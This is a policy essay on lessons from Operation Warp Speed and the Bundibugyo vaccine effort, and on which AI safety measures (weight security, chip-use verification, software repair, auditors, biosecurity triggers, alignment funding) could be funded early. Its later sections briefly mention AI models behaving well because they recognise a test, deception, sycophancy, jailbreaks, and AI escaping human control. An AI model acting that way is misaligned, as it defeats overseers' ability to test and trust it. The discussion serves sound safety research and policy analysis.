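More money might not have prevented this. A monoclonal antibody attaches to one spot on the virus, so a mutation there can make it useless, while a vaccine makes the body produce many different antibodies. So the treatments' weaker record can't show how much of the vaccines' success came from better funding and management. D'Souza and colleagues say that a precise assessment needs more research.

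### Alzheimer's disease and carbon removal

D'Souza and colleagues also apply their conditions to two problems outside the pandemic. The table summarizes their judgments.

| Condition | COVID-19 vaccines | Alzheimer's disease | Carbon removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| National importance | High | High | High |
| Urgency | Very high | Lower, because new cases arrive steadily | High, to avoid the worst warming |
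| Unusual coordination | Health agencies, the military and companies | Little, because Congress already funds research in the usual way | Dozens of offices in several departments |
| Well-defined goal | 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine | Hard to set without more basic research | Tons removed each year for less than $100 each |
| Inadequate market | Yes | No, because a cure would be very profitable | Yes, because the buyer gets almost none of the benefit |

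D'Souza and colleagues reject a full program for Alzheimer's disease but would borrow parts of the method. The government could support neglected approaches and help companies find trial volunteers faster. Trials of treatments that slow the disease take so long that they use up much of a drug's patent term. They suggest that longer patents would address this more directly than a crash program.

The profit argument against a crash program for Alzheimer's drugs is weaker than it looks. As with a vaccine, a company may earn about the same from a drug whether it arrives now or in a year, so the market may deliver a cure later than the public would want. A better reason to reject a crash program is that the science is immature, and building factories early saves no time when nobody knows what they should make.

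Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2022 that each ton emitted does $190 of harm. D'Souza and colleagues suggest aiming to remove a billion tons a year by 2030, 3 billion by 2040 and 6 billion by 2050, at less than $100 a ton. The efforts they list as of 2024 were much smaller. For example, the Department of Energy had committed up to $100 million to pilot projects, and a group of companies called Frontier had raised $925 million to buy carbon removal in advance.

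Carbon removal has a goal that is easy to measure, and at those prices the benefit would exceed the cost. But at $100 a ton, removing 6 billion tons would cost $600 billion a year, about 20 times the highest estimate for all of Warp Speed. D'Souza and colleagues compare a crash program to a sprint that nobody can sustain for long, and carbon removal would have to continue for decades, so it fits worse than their table of conditions suggests. A short program might still suit a narrower goal, such as testing several removal methods at full scale.

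Christopher Snyder, one of the four economists and policy researchers behind the paper, also codirects the Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs pull funding and has advised Frontier. This connection is a reason to want an independent assessment of the paper's argument.

### A framework based on famous projects

D'Souza and colleagues drew their conditions largely from programs that worked. To find earlier missions, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic chatbot, for important US government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline. They removed answers that were obviously not missions, such as the New Deal, and kept projects that cost more than $1 billion in 2023 dollars. This left seven innovation programs, including the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Warp Speed, and four programs that spread existing technology, such as the interstate highways.

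They acknowledge that the choice was subjective and that different criteria would give a different list. A more serious problem is that a chatbot is likely to name famous projects, and many projects are famous because they succeeded. Crash programs that failed with little publicity, like the work on anthrax, are easy to miss.

One program on the list, the Strategic Defense Initiative of 1984–1993, was a clear disappointment. It cost $63 billion in 2023 dollars and never produced the space-based missile defense it was meant to build. It had money, powerful sponsors and urgency, but much of its technology was immature. Its failure fits the maturity condition, yet D'Souza and colleagues cite it and the other six programs, including the 39-year Space Shuttle program, as evidence that tightly organized missions can build new systems quickly.

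A fairer test would start with every crash program the government has tried, including the forgotten ones. Researchers would rate each program on the five conditions using only what people knew at the start, then check whether the ratings predicted success. Until someone does this, the conditions are a sensible but untested checklist. The Institute for Progress gives similar advice, but that adds little support because two of the paper's four researchers work there and the institute helped fund the paper.

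The conditions also leave out uptake. A vaccine program could meet all five and still disappoint if a third of the public refused the vaccine.

### After the emergency

D'Souza and colleagues write that after Slaoui left, Warp Speed quickly returned to more ordinary bureaucratic procedures, and the government struggled to coordinate work on vaccines for new variants. Irvin Stewart, a senior official in the office that ran research during the Second World War, similarly recalled that nobody could hold the group together once the pressure of war had lifted.

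Small delays became harder to fix without a central team. By early 2023, several groups wanted to test vaccines against a wide range of coronavirus variants. According to the Institute for Progress, US Customs held up one group's monkeys, which delayed its animal trial by months. During Warp Speed, someone would probably have had the authority to get the monkeys released.

In April 2023 the Biden administration announced Project NextGen, a $5 billion program to develop better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Its aims included nasal vaccines that might block infection and vaccines that protect against more variants. Warp Speed's successor had dissolved 16 months earlier, so NextGen had to rebuild some of the coordination. It also had a harder scientific goal and less public urgency than Warp Speed.

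Parts of the method can continue with ordinary funding. In August 2026, BARDA increased a prize competition for antiviral drugs to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). BARDA gave nine teams $2.5 million each and will pay further prizes as drug candidates reach milestones. The drugs are meant to work against whole families of viruses, including those that cause dengue and Zika. At this early stage, spreading money over several small projects makes more sense than building factories.

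### A vaccine within 100 days

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. CEPI, the vaccine organization that helped set up COVAX, is one of its main supporters. Moderna took 340 days from a finished design to authorization in 2020, so meeting the goal would mean cutting that time by more than two-thirds.

The FDA's 2020 rules would make the 100-day goal practically impossible for a vaccine like Moderna's. The four weeks between doses and the two months of safety follow-up take about 89 days, which leaves about 11 days to design the vaccine, make it and complete the early trials. A vaccine could meet the goal only if regulators accepted less follow-up or relied more on immune responses and on evidence from earlier vaccines built on the same platform. Researchers would have to gather much of that evidence before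 the threat appeared.

In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of the Bundibugyo virus, which has tested how close the world is to the goal. Bundibugyo is related to the virus that caused the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. There was a licensed vaccine for that virus but none for Bundibugyo.

The early work went quickly. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI funded three vaccines, each using a different technology, within two weeks of the international emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of one vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials. Researchers injected the first volunteers 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in West Africa. By late August, CEPI's portfolio had grown to five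 candidates (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026).

But the first of these vaccines did not enter an effectiveness trial until 30 November, 199 days after the DRC declared the outbreak. The trial had begun in October with Ervebo, the vaccine licensed for the West African virus. By the end of November the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Preparation had shortened the work before the first injection much more than the work after it. Getting from the first human trial to the effectiveness trial took about four months, roughly as long as it had taken Moderna in 2020.

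CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses. If the vaccine works, some doses will be ready at once. Getting them to people may be harder. The trial recruits contacts of confirmed patients, so it depends on health workers finding those contacts. Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that contact tracing and other local measures were too weak to support a vaccine rollout.

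Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, also warned that the late-stage trials would face delays without another $128 million. CEPI has an interest in that claim, but the sum was less than 1% of Warp Speed's $18 billion. This shows a limit of the "national importance" condition. The outbreak mattered greatly to the DRC, but the countries that could most easily pay for a crash program had much less at stake.

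CEPI is also trying to secure money between emergencies. In September 2026 Norway and Britain pledged up to $240 million toward its plan for 2027–2031, and Ethiopia promised continued support, according to CEPI (2026).

### The American retreat from mRNA

The US government has become less willing to fund mRNA, one of the technologies that sped up the 2020 vaccines. HHS began winding down 22 mRNA projects in August 2025, and had already revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) reports that HHS also rejected or canceled proposals it had not yet funded, including some from Pfizer and Sanofi.

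Under the decision, HHS let some final-stage contracts continue but said it would start no new mRNA projects through BARDA, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS to stop funding mRNA vaccine development under BARDA*. The decision didn't affect other mRNA work funded by the department, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). But BARDA is the agency that prepares for emergencies, so the cuts affected the work most relevant to a future Warp Speed.

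By late 2026 the FDA had approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, but Pecci (2026) warned in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that public skepticism could limit its impact. Experts also cautioned that the approval didn't mean the government had embraced the technology, according to Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*. Moderna's mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo, funded by CEPI, was due to join the trial in the DRC. BARDA had awarded $36 million to the nonprofit developer IAVI for a different Bundibugyo candidate (IAVI, 2026).

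The Bundibugyo outbreak suggests that mRNA isn't the only fast option. Oxford University's vaccine, which uses the same viral vector technology as its COVID-19 vaccine, was the first one designed for Bundibugyo to enter the effectiveness trial. Still, nobody knows in advance which technology will work against a new virus, and a country that stops developing one of them has fewer ways to succeed.

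## Which AI safety measures could be started before they are known to be needed?

Governments and companies could already pay for the slowest parts of several AI safety measures, such as secure buildings, test equipment, trained auditors and stocks of protective gear. The first stage usually costs far less than the full measure, and some of what it buys would be useful even if the full measure were never needed. By late 2026, software repair had made the most practical progress. Protection against theft by foreign states and technology for checking how others use AI chips still consisted mainly of plans, drafts and small experiments.

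### Who wants to copy the program?

The Institute for Progress cites Operation Warp Speed as a model of "defensive acceleration", in which a government speeds up technology that protects people from a danger. *The Launch Sequence*, the institute's collection of project proposals mostly from August 2025, applies the idea to AI. The projects include using AI to repair open-source software, detecting new pathogens early and protecting AI models from foreign spies.

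The institute gives Operation Warp Speed too much credit. It cites the first fully approved mRNA vaccine, but that vaccine was Pfizer's, and Warp Speed did not fund its development. Moderna's trials and the factories built early are better precedents.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls for an Operation Warp Speed for cyber defense. Under its plan, the government would decide which organizations need help first, turn the best AI models into tools those organizations can use, and deliver the tools. The plan gives delivery as much attention as development. Warp Speed's planners gave delivery less attention than development, and vaccination fell behind supply in its first weeks.

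Others want a crash program to build more powerful AI. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed that the government set goals, coordinate computing power and fund ambitious research. He was certain that such a program could produce, within a year, an AI system that does ten years of AI research in one year.

AI itself is a poor fit for a crash program. One of D'Souza and colleagues' conditions for such a program is that the market would deliver too little or too late, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to build AI. Faster AI progress would also leave less time to prepare defenses. Laye's case is stronger on security, where he thinks AI companies lack experience dealing with foreign spies and need the government's help.

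### The adaptation buffer

An adaptation buffer is the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability, when people can build defenses. *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, credits the concept to Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that although training the best model gets more expensive every year, matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Something that takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Restricting access can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but keeping it from everyone forever would require ever more intrusive surveillance, so Toner would rather use the delay to prepare.

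She suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can hold back their most capable models for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities so that preparation starts sooner. She admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a way to make models that have already been released much better at hacking. Her argument covers only people misusing AI, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

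The underlying idea is a little older. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues urged governments to reduce the harm expected from a given AI ability at a given level of spread, because the spread becomes harder to control as more developers appear.

The buffer is probably shorter than a year in some fields. Ee and Kraprayoon write that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best models by about eight months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models with cyber abilities similar to those of the best American ones or will have them in slightly less than a year.

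Many defenses take longer than eight months to build. Sponsors of a measure that takes two years would have to start before the dangerous ability exists, when they can't be sure they will need the measure. If a measure takes only six weeks, they can wait for the evidence. At-risk spending therefore makes most sense for the slow parts of a defense.

### Protecting model weights from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. In 2024 RAND defined five levels of security for weights. The highest, Security Level 5, is meant to stop the most important operations of the world's most capable intelligence services.

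Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, equate such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. Under their draft, a developer would keep the weights in a part of its network that has no connection to the outside world. Physical limits on outgoing data would stop an intruder from copying the weights even if every other defense had failed. These limits work because the files are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a spy could memorize an idea and pass it on by word of mouth, but nobody could do that with terabytes of weights.

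Buildings, chips and people take the longest to prepare. A site needs shielding against stray electromagnetic signals, staff need deep background checks, and new security features in AI chips take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force works with engineers from the leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators, put these slow items in their first draft and left many quicker ones for later. They aim to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a company to reach Security Level 5 within six months of deciding to.

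That may be too late. The main use they have in mind is protecting a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

A government could begin with a small site. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, Sella Nevo recommends starting with pilot facilities that only run finished models, then building full-scale sites that would cost tens of billions of dollars. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite RAND's estimates that a secure facility for running finished models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. The proof of concept would cost less than 1% as much as even a $10 billion site.

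RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could build these data centers today with proven technology. Thiergart and colleagues list features that today's AI chips still lack. The two positions are compatible because running one finished model with fixed software and few connections is much easier to secure than training and research. But the site RAND considers ready to build wouldn't protect the research company that most needs protection. It would be more useful as a secure place to keep a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

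If the danger never came, a government could still use a pilot site for sensitive work, so it would lose only part of the money. Building at full scale now is riskier. The standard is only at version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private background checks are thorough enough or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites. If the links prove unsafe, a company that has spread its training across several sites might have to redesign them, much as the Pentagon had to rework F-35s it had bought before testing ended.

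Most of the work so far has been writing standards and guidance. The task force published its draft in March 2026. The agenda for a July workshop on data center security, held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included the draft and a RAND standard for Security Level 3 (NIST, 2026). NIST also wrote its own draft guidance and took comments until 25 September, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* by the law firm Wiley. Fist and colleagues wrote in August that no commercial AI data center was close to Security Level 5.

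### Verifying how others use AI chips

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rival countries would be unlikely to accept limits they couldn't check. AI verification means checking how someone uses AI chips without learning their secrets.

Fist and colleagues describe four approaches:

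- **Meters.** Devices attached to a data center record its power use, which differs between training a model and running one.
- **Chip features.** Secure parts inside the chip report facts about the work it is doing.
- **Spot checks.** Inspectors' equipment reruns a small sample of the work to confirm that it matches what the owner declared.
- **AI inspectors.** A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the owner has kept the agreement, and then erases its memory.

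None of these is mature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. Chip features will probably take the longest because chipmakers have to design them in, while meters can go into existing buildings. Every approach also needs testing against people trying to cheat. For example, the owner of a data center might disguise training by making its power use look like that of a model in ordinary use.

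Equipment and competitions are the easiest things to buy early. One rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. Fist and colleagues suggest a contest in which teams get small clusters, make mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating on them undetected or for catching another team cheating. They also propose a public-private consortium to set goals, share equipment and build a pilot data center that outsiders can verify.

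The four approaches make a sensible portfolio because they have different technical weaknesses. But they also share a weakness, as the six Warp Speed vaccines did. None of the four can inspect a data center that its owner has hidden, so Fist and colleagues also want intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centers.

If nobody signs an agreement, the servers will still have other uses, though they will lose value quickly as better chips appear. Companies could also use some of the technology to prove claims to each other, for example that none of them trained a model on dangerous virus research. Most of the money spent on salaries and special-purpose devices would be wasted.

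Moving fast also carries a political risk, because other governments may not trust technology that the United States developed alone. Fist and colleagues accept this risk because involving more countries would take longer. Their choice would make sense for a vaccine, which works whether or not a rival government trusts its maker. But a verification device is useless if the other side refuses to install it, so it might be worth a few months' delay to let foreign experts examine the design.

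The consortium was still a proposal in August 2026, and no organization had the job of making the technology ready for use.

### Repairing software before attackers have the same tools

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave its new model, Claude Mythos, to a small group of organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking to release widely right away.

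In May 2025, 11 months before Glasswing, Ee and Kraprayoon described a similar coalition and named some of the same organizations. Those 11 months would have been enough time to choose partners, agree on contracts and decide which software to examine first, even though nobody knew when a model like Mythos would appear. Such preparation costs little and loses little of its value if the model comes late.

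The head start over the public was short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Attackers could do more with a comparable model without those safeguards. Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to use one widely by the end of 2026, about eight months after Glasswing began.

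The federal government has tried to give defenders early access too. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have let trusted agencies and operators of critical infrastructure use new models up to 90 days before others. The White House withdrew it hours before the planned signing, reportedly over concern that the order could hold back American AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026). A later order set up voluntary early access of up to 30 days.

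With AI this capable, writing a repair for a software flaw, testing it and getting people to install it now take longer than finding the flaw. Testing matters because a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world.

Hospitals and water utilities need extra help because many have old systems and few security staff. The government could pay now for tools that suit them. The federal program UPGRADE is already investing more than $40 million in automatic repair tools for hospitals, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test them in. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest that agencies promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which is a form of pull funding. They also suggest that the government pay engineers to work inside these organizations.

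Little of this spending would be wasted, since criminals already exploit software flaws without advanced AI. Holding back a useful model has larger drawbacks. Customers wait longer for its benefits, outsiders can't easily check the developer's claims about it, and organizations outside the chosen group stay exposed.

The Institute for Progress warns that defenders can also act too early. Proving mathematically that all critical software is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI might suddenly make it affordable. The institute would wait, while measuring AI's progress and fixing slow government purchasing rules so that agencies can buy quickly if the price falls. Vaccine makers had no such reason to wait, because nobody expected factories to become much cheaper within a year.

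One round of repairs won't be enough. Fist and colleagues report that AI's cyber abilities double roughly every five months. At that rate they triple in eight months, so by the time attackers can use one generation of models, a much stronger one exists. Repairs therefore need steady funding more than a one-time crash program.

### Hiring auditors before the standards are ready

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies met officials from the administration's AI task force in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

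*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and board reviews are also due that month. The deadline for hiring people to check the controls is therefore a month before the deadline for deciding what the controls must achieve.

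This overlap saves at least the month that hiring would have taken after the standards came out. An auditor also has to learn how a company works before judging it. In January, auditors can do work that almost any standard would require, such as listing the models in use, finding out who has access to them and checking what the company monitors.

A company might hire a firm that is good at computer security, then find that the standards require tests of a model's behavior. It might have to renegotiate the contract or repeat early checks. These losses would be small, probably a few weeks of fees, if the first contracts are short and easy to change. A more serious danger is that the companies and their new auditors press for standards that fit the audits they have already planned.

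Warp Speed avoided this danger because the FDA had decided in advance what standard a vaccine had to meet, whereas under the accord, hiring comes before the standard is set.

It is also unclear who may call themselves an AI auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this gap a loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, warns that firms that do the work properly could lose business to firms that don't. Both auditors have an interest in the answer, since established audit firms would gain from strict entry rules. But they are right about the incentive, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a cheap and lenient one. Waiting another month wouldn't solve this unless someone also set rules for auditors.

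Skilled people will probably take longer to obtain than anything else this measure needs, and the government could start paying for them now. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. The office would place staff inside AI companies and organize a group of outside evaluators. Even if no dangerous model ever appeared, most of these people's training would still be useful, because they could test whether models are reliable enough for hospitals, banks or the military.

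### Biological defenses and agreed triggers

A trigger is an observable event that people agree in advance should set off a particular action. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) gives an example from 2023, when the H5N1 flu virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus had been spreading from person to person, the United States would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president.

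He thinks AI needs similar triggers and proposes three:

| Warning sign | Action paired with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert | Independent experts test AI models for dangerous abilities before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace their output |
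| AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA suppliers and automated laboratories screen more orders and customers |

Officials should fund testing and screening before these signs appear, because they need both to detect the signs. A DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders, for example, may never notice a dangerous sequence. Larger spending can wait for the signs if officials would rather not commit the money without evidence. The Institute for Progress suggests that signs of dangerous biological ability in an unreleased model could prompt the government to stockpile protective equipment and monitor wastewater for new pathogens.

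Even those purchases may have to start sooner. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers are held back mainly by what they don't know, and AI can help with that. Defenders depend more on factories and equipment, which AI speeds up less. They recommend several purchases that don't wait for a trigger:

- $80 million a year to add genetic sequencing to the monitoring of travelers, wastewater and patients
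- Reserves of respirators and medical supplies
- Factories that stay in operation between emergencies
- Advance orders for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses
- Large trials of ways to clean indoor air, such as a type of ultraviolet light

The failures at Emergent's Baltimore plant are a strong argument for keeping factories running.

It remains uncertain how much AI helps an amateur make a biological weapon. The effect that researchers had measured by mid-2025 wasn't statistically significant, but models have since improved on every biology benchmark, according to Fist and colleagues. Most of these defenses against biological weapons would also help in a natural outbreak, so officials should include natural pandemics when they estimate how likely they are to need a stock of respirators. This makes early purchase easier to justify.

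By October 2026 much of this had yet to happen. A bipartisan Senate bill on DNA screening hadn't moved since January. Panjabi also criticized the White House accord, which covers biosecurity, for leaving companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

### When is early spending worthwhile, and who would pay?

The break-even rule for vaccine factories also works for AI. Suppose that a verification program costs $1 billion, that there is a 20% chance of needing it, and that starting now would make it ready 18 months sooner. These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. If D is the harm done by each month of delay, early spending pays when

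0.2 × 18 × D > 0.8 × $1 billion

The two sides are equal when D is about $222 million a month. The harm here comes from governments wanting an agreement but being unable to check whether others are complying with it. They might continue a dangerous race, or stop useful AI work that a more precise agreement would have allowed.

The answer depends heavily on the probability.

| Chance that the program is needed | Monthly harm at which starting early breaks even |
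|---|---|
| 1% | $5.5 billion |
| 5% | $1.06 billion |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 20% | $222 million |
| 50% | $56 million |

Someone who thinks the chance is 1% needs to expect 25 times as much harm as someone who thinks it is 20%. Even $5.5 billion is less than 4% of the lowest estimate that Athey, Kremer and their colleagues gave for the pandemic's monthly cost to the US economy. That comparison shows that the harm could be large enough, but nobody has a reliable estimate of what a month without AI verification would cost.

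The technology might also fail. If there is a 20% chance that governments will want it and a 50% chance that it will work, the spending has only a 10% chance of paying off, and the break-even harm rises to $500 million a month. The 18 months may also be optimistic. With about 50 people in the field, $1 billion is $20 million per person, and much of it would probably remain unspent while new people learned the work.

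A smaller first stage is easier to defend. With the same 20% chance, spending $100 million on test equipment and prizes would break even if it saved only six months and each month was worth about $67 million. The results would also show whether the rest of the money was worth spending.

Companies are unlikely to pay for enough of this themselves. Nevo gives two reasons in his essay on security. A company suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and a company that spends heavily on protection may fall behind rivals that don't. The same reasoning applies to verification, which has few paying customers until governments make an agreement.

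Fist and colleagues propose that companies contribute chips, philanthropists fund prizes, and federal research agencies pay for prototypes and basic science. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* proposes a similar split for AI security research in general, with the government paying for staff, companies providing models and computing power, and universities providing researchers. It estimates that agencies could begin by redirecting 5–10% of their existing AI research money. Ee and Kraprayoon think banks and pension funds might help pay for software repair because they would lose so much from a wave of cyberattacks.

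The Federation would choose the type of funding by how mature the technology is, with quick grants for early research and advance purchase commitments where the goal is clear. This matches the experience with vaccines, where a purchase order was enough for Pfizer but Moderna needed money for its trials. Most verification methods are at a much earlier stage than either vaccine was in 2020, so they first need push funding, which pays for the research up front.

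Other countries should arguably contribute too, since they would share the benefit. If half of the harm falls on Americans and the United States counts only that half, worldwide harm has to reach about $444 million a month before the hypothetical program is worth its full cost to American taxpayers.

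## What in AI safety can money not speed up?

Money alone can't settle how to tell whether an AI system is safe, and it may do little to speed up research in which each result depends on the one before. It also can't remove the danger of releasing a model before its tests are finished, or make people install a defense. AI that can do research may ease some of these limits, and developers could gain time by slowing their work.

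### Research without an agreed test of success

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has no agreed target product profile and no equivalent of a phase 3 trial. The vaccine companies knew what efficacy the FDA wanted and roughly how many COVID-19 cases they needed to show it. Alignment researchers can't count cases in the same way, because the failures that worry them most would come from models more capable than any that exist. A model may also behave well in a test because it has recognized that it is being tested.

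Experts often disagree even about which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident about which proposal was better. They estimate that human researchers would agree with those choices only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement would presumably be lower on the closer comparisons they left out, so two expert panels could easily fund quite different research.

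Some alignment failures are easier to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that public benchmarks already cover deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure. The best methods reduced them significantly and left the models' general abilities largely intact.

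These benchmarks resemble the antibody tests of 2020, which were quick but couldn't show who was protected. Nobody knows what benchmark score would show that a much more capable model is safe, and finding out by experience could be disastrous.

A funder can offer a prize for reducing one measurable failure, but it can't write a contract for alignment as a whole. For that, it has to pay for research up front (push funding) and rely on experts to judge what to try.

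### Would more researchers finish sooner?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a team of alignment researchers four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer with their own vision starts a new research direction instead of advancing someone else's. He has tried and failed to get several people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction.

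He illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Forty suitable researchers would finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. With 184 researchers, the 900 person-years would take only five years, but the whole project would still take 25 because adding people doesn't shorten the long pieces.

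*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a question on the forum LessWrong, gives two of Soares's examples of serial theory work, Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The science behind mRNA vaccines also took decades, because each discovery built on earlier ones.

Soares's conclusion depends on how long the longest piece takes, which nobody has measured. If it took five years instead of 25, 200 researchers could finish in five years, and money would matter a great deal. Soares expects the work to become much easier to divide once somebody finds the right framework, because engineers could then test and improve it in parallel.

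Other researchers have replied that hardly any project goes four times as fast with four times the people, as Brooks found with software. They also see an advantage in newcomers going their own way, because when nobody knows which direction is right, each new one adds a chance of success, as each vaccine candidate did. But this doesn't fully answer Soares, since funding more attempts makes it more likely that one succeeds, and perhaps that a quick one does, without shortening any single attempt.

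Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research moves at the pace of whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of dividing the work and combining the results. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one such means, since it lets a single project use more computing power effectively at once. On this view, a funder could pay for better tools, which might increase the share of alignment research that people can do in parallel.

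### Paying for many approaches at once

Two government programs already spread money over many approaches. One is AI Forge, a joint program announced on 1 June 2026 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. NSF's *AI Forge* lists its three areas as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to make a model misbehave).

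DARPA and NSF chose the research problems partly by drawing on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies (DARPA, 2026). They settled on 15 challenges, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million per project (Griffin, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, 2026). DARPA justifies the public funding in *AI Forge* (2026) by saying that many of the AI problems that matter most for national security have no immediate commercial use, so companies neglect them. This matches D'Souza and colleagues' condition that the market would deliver too little.

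Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million. The project had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries. Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute also offers computing power and advice from its researchers. The projects draw on mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

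Small grants for many projects suit a field at this stage. As with Nelson's fighter prototypes, the expense of trying another approach is small compared with the harm of being stuck with a bad one. Even so, £27 million is well under 1% of the value of Warp Speed's vaccine contracts. When the project began, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

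Such a portfolio helps less if its projects are likely to fail together. Suppose that 60 projects each have a 5% chance of solving the problem. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. Now suppose that all 60 rest on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, they all fail, and if it is right, each has an independent 10% chance of success. Each project's chance is still 5%, but the portfolio's chance falls to about 50%. Paying for another 60 projects with the same weakness would add only about 0.1 percentage points.

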